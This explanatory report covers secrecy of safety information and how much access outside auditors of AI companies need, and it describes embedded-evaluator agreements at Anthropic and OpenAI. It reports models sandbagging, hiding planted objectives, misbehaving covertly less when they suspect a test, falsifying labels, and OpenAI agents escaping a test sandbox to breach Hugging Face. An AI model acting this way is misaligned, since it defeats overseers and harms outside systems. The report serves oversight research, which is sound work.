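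The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), called FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the study inconsistently and taken parts of it out of the building on a personal laptop and a portable device without permission. FERC produced 106 signed confidentiality agreements, 103 of them from industry, but some federal and congressional readers had not signed one. Staff had raised the question of classification in July 2013, but FERC did not ask for a formal review until a year later.

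Wellinghoff said that the study came from public sources and that nobody had told him it might be classified. He acknowledged discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist, but denied releasing specifics. The inspector general found no emails in his account for part of the period and could not fully reconcile his version with the staff's, so the report does not establish who gave the newspaper its details. It also confirmed that there seemed to be no penalty for a leaker who had left the government or had never worked for it.

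Regulators also leak, so a holder does not make a secret safe by refusing outside auditors. Suppose that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file in a given year. With 106 readers, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent, and adding five auditors raises it by less than half a percentage point. If only three people have the file, the same five auditors raise the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. The added risk is similar in both cases, but the second holder will feel it more because its risk has more than doubled. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and an auditor with poor computer security could be far more likely to leak the file.

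This leak caused no obvious harm. Readers learned a number and the general idea of an attack, but the newspaper did not name the substations. The leak probably did little good either, since FERC had ordered mandatory standards for physical security on 7 March, five days before the article appeared. Earlier press coverage of the Metcalf attack probably mattered more. Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC Acknowledges Physical Security Risks to Bulk Power System* (2014) says that the media had first brought the problem to the public's attention, and that FERC's acting chairman nonetheless criticised the Journal for its later story.

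The fourth premise is also that access for selected readers preserves most of the benefit of publication, and Oconee is the better test of this part. The NRC's engineers had the files, understood them and found the problem, but by their own account they could not get the agency to act quickly. An auditor with confidential access can find flaws in the public's place, but can't supply the pressure that voters, insurers and neighbours exert once they know of a flaw. They can exert much of that pressure knowing only the auditor's conclusion, so the fourth premise is far more plausible when the auditor may publish it.

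### Publishing more or controlling more

People who favour wider publication can argue that those who hold safety information judge its danger badly and have reasons to exaggerate it. RAND's specialists overestimated the danger with nothing to gain, and a company or regulator facing embarrassment also has incentives to overclassify. Secrecy also removes pressure to repair the weakness that supposedly justifies it. Duke's original deadline for flood protection at Oconee was November 2011, but by September 2012 it had moved to 2016. People living near a plant bear the risk in the meantime, and they cannot object or move away in response to a risk they don't know about.

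The best argument for tighter control is that publication is irreversible, whereas a withheld document can still be released later. Defenders have to protect every site because an attacker needs only one weak one, and some weaknesses take a decade to repair. The benefits of openness are also uncertain. Few members of the public will read a flood study, and years of publicity did not get Oconee all of its protection. If auditors can find most of the flaws, the public loses little by waiting for publication.

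Whether to keep safety information secret depends first on whether the danger exists without an attacker. A dam can fail without being attacked, so hiding a weakness in it leaves people exposed to accidents. A list of critical substations matters mainly if somebody intends to attack them, so keeping it secret protects against most of the danger.

As a rough calculation, suppose that publicity would bring an adequate flood wall at Oconee forward by five years. At the engineer's failure rate of 2.8 in 10,000 a year, the earlier wall would avoid about one chance in 700 of a disaster. Publication would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of successful sabotage by more than that. At Duke's rate, the break-even point is about one in 15,000, so secrecy is much easier to justify. The answer depends on the dam's failure rate, which outside engineers could not properly debate while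 the studies were secret.

The speed of repair and the number of outsiders who could use the information also matter. The table applies these tests to several items.

| Item | Would it add to what an attacker can find? | How soon could the holder remove the weakness? | Who else could use it to improve safety? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Jocassee Dam fails, and depth of the flood | A little | Years | Dam engineers, residents, state officials | Publish |
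| How to breach the dam | Yes | Years, if ever | Very few | Auditors only |
| The finding that losing nine substations could black out the country | A little | Years | Legislators, customers | Publish |
| The list of thirty critical substations | Yes, it ranks the targets | Years | Their owners | Owners and auditors |
| This week's guard rota | Yes | Days | Almost nobody | Auditors only, until it changes |
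| A jailbreak that works on one company's model | Yes | Days or weeks | Other AI companies | Publish after repair |

The NRC would probably dispute the first row, because a saboteur could learn from the flood depth that breaching the dam would be worth the trouble. The agency could settle this by asking professional attack planners whether the figure would change their choice of target, as RAND did in 2004. For the last row, if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, publication should wait until those companies have fixed them too.

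## How much access an AI audit needs

Auditors can find flaws on the public's behalf only if they have enough access. An AI company can give them different levels of access to a model, from its answers to its inner workings, and can decide separately whether to let them see related records and talk to the people who work on it. Companies and auditors disagree about how much access an audit needs, and until recently they had very little evidence for their arguments.

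### Inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through dozens of layers of calculation, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token the model could write next. The model's weights determine these calculations and stay the same until someone trains the model further.

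An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. One correct, detailed answer is enough to show that a model can help with a dangerous task, but even a thousand refusals are weaker evidence that it can't, because a different wording might have worked. Much also depends on whether the company includes the model's chain of thought or a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training. The most harmful leak at this level of access is a set of working jailbreaks. Someone who can send enough questions can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

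Output probabilities can show an auditor that a model came close to giving a dangerous answer, even when it refused. If a model begins to comply with a dangerous request once in 5,000 tries, an auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. An auditor who can read the probabilities may notice the risk in a single query. These probabilities are also useful to a rival. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture.

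An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for information that doesn't appear in its output. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise, for example, the activations that accompany a false statement. An auditor could use one to test a company's claim that its model does not knowingly deceive users. But leaked activations would help a competitor reconstruct parts of the model.

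Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that changes the weights. An auditor can use it to remove a model's refusals and see what the model can do without them. This is a good way to test a claim that the model lacks some dangerous skill. A company can offer fine-tuning through its own interface without handing over the weights. An auditor who holds the weights can run any test, but a thief who copies them can run the model without filters or bans, and the company can never withdraw the stolen copy. White-box access means access to activations and weights, along with unrestricted fine-tuning.

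### Outside the model

Many safety claims are about the company more than the model. An auditor who can search the training data can check a company's claim that it removed pathogen research. *AI Deception* (2025) describes using keyword searches and clustering to trace a suspicious behaviour to the training data that may have caused it. But a leak of the data would show competitors how the company selects it, one of its more valuable secrets.

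Internal documents, such as test reports and records of release decisions, show whether a company followed its own rules. An attacker who obtained them would learn which weaknesses the company knows about. Logs contain customers' conversations, but they also record what the model and its filters did in use, so an auditor can check whether a filter ran or whether an AI agent tried to get round its restrictions.

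Staff can explain how people apply a policy in practice, and may mention undocumented problems. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### Two versions of the same scale

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and fuller descriptions of the company's own tests, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds activations, full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

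Time also counts as part of access. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and AL1 and AL2 both set that as their minimum. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week.

RUSI adopted the three labels in May 2026 but defined them differently. It also published a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access.

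| What the auditor gets | Level in Charnock and colleagues | Level in RUSI | Risks that RUSI rates high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | AL1 | AL1 | Jailbreaks |
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 | Jailbreaks |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | AL1 | AL2 | None |
| Output probabilities | AL2 | AL2 | Jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | AL2 | Tampering, jailbreaks, use as a weapon, access that outlasts the audit |
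| Activations | AL3 | AL2 for a selection, AL3 for all | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Weights | No entry | AL3 | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Detailed training data | AL3 | AL3 | Rebuilding the model's abilities, accidental exposure |

RUSI found some risk in every type of access in its matrix, and the most in access that lets an auditor change the model. Its ratings come from published research, reported incidents and workshops with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. RUSI calls the ratings indicative, and they don't estimate how often an auditor would cause a leak. The matrix doesn't cover interviews with staff.

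The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in one category of access. This overstates the danger of letting auditors read activations, because an auditor who reads them through the company's own interface has no copy of the weights to lose.

"Grey-box" is an even looser term. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean partial access to the model's internals, such as output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the weights or training data. If a contract specifies only "grey-box access", the auditor could get either, so the contract should list the items the auditor will receive.

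### Levels of assurance

An access level describes what the auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much readers can rely on the audit's conclusion.

| Level | Access and duration | Should catch | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers, chain of thought and output scores from several versions; a few documents and interviews; weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
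| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments; months | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All internals and training data; authority to examine any system and interview anyone relevant; years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
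| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware, by several independent teams; continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they cannot test. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they also thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

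More access alone does not raise an audit's assurance level. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. METR's autumn work at Anthropic included the interviews and internal data of an AAL-2 audit, but it covered only the pace of research, so it provides little evidence about the company's safety as a whole.

The levels are proposals, and the entries in the "should catch" column are informed judgements. Nobody has planted faults in an AI company to find out which level of audit detects them. The terms aren't standardised either. AAL-1 includes output scores, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher access levels, even though the two papers share two authors and appeared in the same month.

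### Trading access for data

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment on how access affects audits. The auditors were small neural networks with 500 to 200,000 parameters. Each received evidence from a model and learned from labelled examples to predict the correct audit finding. The researchers varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was, which was their measure of compute. They ran every combination 64 times.

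One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. For reasonably large auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

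In another task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The test used 1,500 small classifiers and scored each auditor by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Seeing the raw output score added 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. With everything visible, the average auditor reached only about 0.7.

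The remaining task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, an auditor scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less.

Data and access can therefore partly replace each other, but only if the evidence shows up in the model's outputs. In the lie test, thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer, and for one of the four models they did so completely. A company that refuses to reveal activations could offer many more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. They gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour,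 which is very hard to find from outputs even with the whole training set. The manipulation task supports their view, since no number of queries helped an auditor that saw only predictions.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra transcripts tended to lower the score. Testing on unfamiliar kinds of lies is more realistic, because an auditor does not know in advance how a model might deceive.

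Small trained networks also differ from the human auditors they stand in for. They cannot choose a follow-up question or read a memo, and they learn from thousands of labelled cases that a human team would not have. Goyal and colleagues describe the networks' scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could do with the same resources. The scores are better evidence of which resources matter for each task than of how well a real audit would go.

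### Auditing games

Researchers have also tested auditors on models with planted faults. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game in which teams looked for an objective that had been deliberately hidden in a model. Teams with the model's weights and training data found it, but the one team that could only query the model did not. This is the best-known result in favour of deep access, but it includes only one query-only team. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed.

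*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at UK AISI, in which auditors with deep access still failed to classify most of the models correctly. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging), and a second team had to identify those models. With 160 person-hours, the models' answers and probes on their activations, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

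Training was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors could not use improvement to tell which models were sandbagging. Auditors can still use fine-tuning to measure a model's best performance without determining whether it was hiding anything.

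*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and ran a much larger comparison. It built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat. With the best tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped on the models that were easiest to audit, but they brought no such gain on the harder ones and often made the agent do worse. One cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

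The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards, and it often failed to use good evidence that its tools supplied. A more capable investigator might get more from the activations. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that black-box access is less useful. The most successful tool requires a way of querying the model that an ordinary chat window does not offer, but a company could allow it without revealing any of the model's weights.

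### The dispute over deeper access

The main argument for giving auditors deeper access is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing non-profit AVERI, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted speculation about being in a test from the model's reasoning, the share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such speculation, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor with black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning, so cannot measure this effect.

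Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness stated in the written reasoning. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.

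Four months later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that even this access is too little. It cited an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

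Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies agreed. The o3 figures still support the fairly strong conclusion that black-box tests can understate misbehaviour by nearly half. Such tests do have some value, because the model misbehaved in many runs even when it suspected it was being tested.

The companies answer that each level of access gives a thief more to steal. RUSI's examples include Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network soon after Meta sent it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by querying them in bulk. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of its AI computing systems.

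These cases show that the danger is real, but only the first involved outsiders with special access, and in that case Meta had given out copies of the weights. An auditor rarely needs a copy, because it can read activations and fine-tune a model on the company's own machines or in a secure enclave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that employee-like access can be deeper than remote testing allows, and under stronger security controls. Charnock and colleagues thought that companies could already provide AL2 and that it was unlikely to pose significant security risks. The companies' argument is strongest for copies of the weights and for detailed training methods, which an auditor could reveal by talking.

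### Matching access to the claim

An audit team can avoid much of this dispute by starting with the claim it has to check and asking what evidence could prove the claim wrong. If a lender's model treats two groups differently, the difference would appear in its outputs, so the team needs many queries but no access to the model's internals. To test a claim that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen, the team needs several weeks, the ability to fine-tune the model, and a version that does not refuse requests.

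Auditors can check some claims with little or no access to the model. Even a full view of Claude's activations would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, and to estimate the pace of the company's research, METR needed access to staff and internal data more than access to the models.

Claims that a model will not turn against its developers need the most. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) breaks the safety argument into four parts, each of which calls for different evidence:

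- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. The auditor needs the training data and the records of how the company scored the model's behaviour.
- Thorough tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so. The auditor needs the raw reasoning and activations, and a way to reduce the model's awareness of the test.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company. The auditor needs logs from every internal use, and an independent check that the list of uses is complete.
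- The company would notice such reasoning if it occurred. The auditor needs to run the company's monitors on planted examples.

A team with only the weights could make progress on just the second of these, and a team with only the logs could make progress on just the third.

When a company and an outside evaluator cannot agree on what access a claim requires, Apollo Research suggests a default of parity, in which the evaluator gets access equivalent to what the company's own staff relied on to reach their conclusion. The exception is when the company can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. Parity is a sensible starting point because a company that used activations to support its claim would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid deep tests, so auditors need a way to request access that the company's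 own staff never used.

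## The terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access close to that of their own staff. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, whether or not its rivals did. According to Amodei's description, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

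Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. By then, details of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by partnering with an auditor for a week and showing it only a finished model. When OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

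### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) printed excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information included the terms of the contract and anything the tester had found by using a model that was still unreleased on the planned publication date. One excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

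OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and named reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such reviews. The approval clause therefore did not stop these reports from coming out, but readers could not tell what the reviews had changed. A tester who explained the terms without permission would have broken them.

Testers also had little time, and some still do. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises its three-day test of a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Testers could see the model's written reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, against 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of that awareness and the short test, Apollo Research concluded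 that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend).

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітника* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, quotes the main terms, under which METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

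METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

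METR published its best-known work at Anthropic, the November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research, under a much broader clause that let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", as METR disclosed at the top. The heavy redactions in that assessment therefore don't show how the October clause will work. The October clause might have allowed fewer redactions, because forecasts and research bottlenecks, two of the subjects Anthropic removed, do not obviously fit any of the three categories Anthropic has given as examples. But the examples are not a complete list, and one further category for "information that could help competitors" would cover nearly everything METR had to leave out.

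Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges had criticised the comparison a month earlier, when Amodei first made it. Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

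The objection about authority is correct, and more staff or money would not resolve it. The evidence on closeness is mixed. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, most recently over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own warning threshold for faster research. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would be very unlikely to do that. METR also depends less on the companies financially than Gyges's argument might suggest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though the companies provide access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

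Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and several others. It says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture would find a broader test of independence harder to meet than the rule on shares, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

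### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, and it can sample saved versions of the model from different stages of the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In an earlier test, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the monitoring system for three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

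Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its staff will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

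The other two pilots can be set beside Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Duration | Ongoing, in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
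| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | At first, selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may have removed | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
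| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | The nature of redactions, and whether they are justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it requested and was refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is far from what Altman promised, describing it as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations intend to conduct a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

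Even so, the pilots give evaluators much more time than a pre-release test does. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is two person-years on questions that three days of testing had not firmly answered.

The rights in the last row of the table are probably the biggest change since 2025. Apollo Research calls them "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. If OpenAI refuses to show Transluce the results of a test, the public will not learn the results but will learn that Transluce asked and OpenAI refused. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to refuse only when it can defend the refusal.

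### Conversations with employees

Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the parties call attestation, or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week in July. If Apollo Research has access to the logs, it can look for the gap there. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

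Such a rule is reasonable because a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date, and one engineer's memory doesn't commit the company as a formal statement does. But to request the statement, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI what they heard. If only four people knew that the monitor was off, the company can guess who talked. An engineer who foresees this may say nothing. The public would then lose the finding, and Apollo Research would have no refusal to report.

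OpenAI also decides in advance which employees may speak freely. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

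Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Old messages show what staff thought about a risk before they knew an outsider would ask about it. They also contain a lot of unrelated and commercially valuable discussion. To expose less of it, the parties could agree to let evaluators search only the channels of the projects under examination.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That access can be deep and still limited, since an evaluator may be able to examine one training run closely but be unable to ask staff about another.

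### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is hard to enforce because almost all the evidence that an embedded evaluator collects is confidential. A company that wanted to weaken an unfavourable finding could therefore have the evidence removed and leave only the conclusion. The main protection against this is Apollo Research's right to explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to judge the conclusion.

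How much such a clause matters also depends on the subject of the evaluation. METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 studied whether AI agents could operate inside them without authorisation. METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company risks little by letting an evaluator describe a monitoring flaw it has already fixed, whereas Anthropic had much more to lose from publishing the evidence behind the November assessment.

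Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI's tests, subject to redactions. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about that model. Outsiders have no other way to learn about such models, so the restriction keeps from them the information that an embedded evaluator is best placed to provide. Under the 2025 excerpts, a model counted as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed date of publication. If the new agreement uses the same definition, Transluce could publish its results once OpenAI releases the model, but they would stay secret indefinitely if OpenAI never does.

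OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Its members can check whether the public version fairly reflects the full one and press executives about a model the public has never heard of, but the public has to trust them to do so.

Findings may also appear late because the company wants time to respond. OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, and in one of them it asks for time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Such delays are sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a company's tests are too easy, because it doesn't help attackers.

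### Staff, money and appeals

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when a company is about to show outsiders its unreleased models. But OpenAI could treat past criticism of the company as a conflict of interest, much as the NRC's staff once doubted the expertise of a physicist who opposed them. An evaluator can limit this risk by requiring reasons for each rejection and publishing the number of people rejected.

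Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for its computing and provides devices and desks. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. Free computing is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because an evaluator cannot use it to cover other expenses. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR mostly used its free allowance for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. However, an evaluator that takes no fees needs donors, and one that relies on donated computing can run only the experiments the company's allowance covers.

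If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then raise the matter with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly. This is a better appeal than most private contracts offer, because the committee does not run the product or the research. But the committee belongs to the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is less independent of the company than a court would be. If the committee sides with the company, an evaluator can only report the disagreement or leave.

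### The Hugging Face investigation

Agreements on scope are harder to get right after an accident, when nobody yet knows what went wrong. OpenAI gives a short account of the Hugging Face breach in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company had reduced some safeguards during internal cyber-security tests to measure its models' full abilities. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

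Three outside researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, without access to the main model involved. That is 18 person-days, or about two and a half per question. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140 working days.

Six days with good logs may be enough to establish the sequence of events, such as which control failed first and what the agents did next. Finding out why the agents behaved as they did is harder without access to the model. An investigator with access could rerun the model in the same situation, changing one detail at a time to see what stops the behaviour. If the agents still broke out when their instructions explicitly forbade it, for example, clearer instructions would not fix the problem. Investigators who have only the records of one incident have to infer the cause from what the agents happened to write.

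The agreed list of questions also limited the investigation. Such a list keeps researchers from examining unrelated confidential information, but the most important question may emerge only after the investigation is under way. The terms could let researchers add questions connected with the incident and report any that the company refused to answer.

In July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. It sets out the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident. If a company signed an agreement on these matters before an incident, it would not have to negotiate them in the first days afterwards, when it is under most pressure to control what people say about it.

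### What evaluators demand

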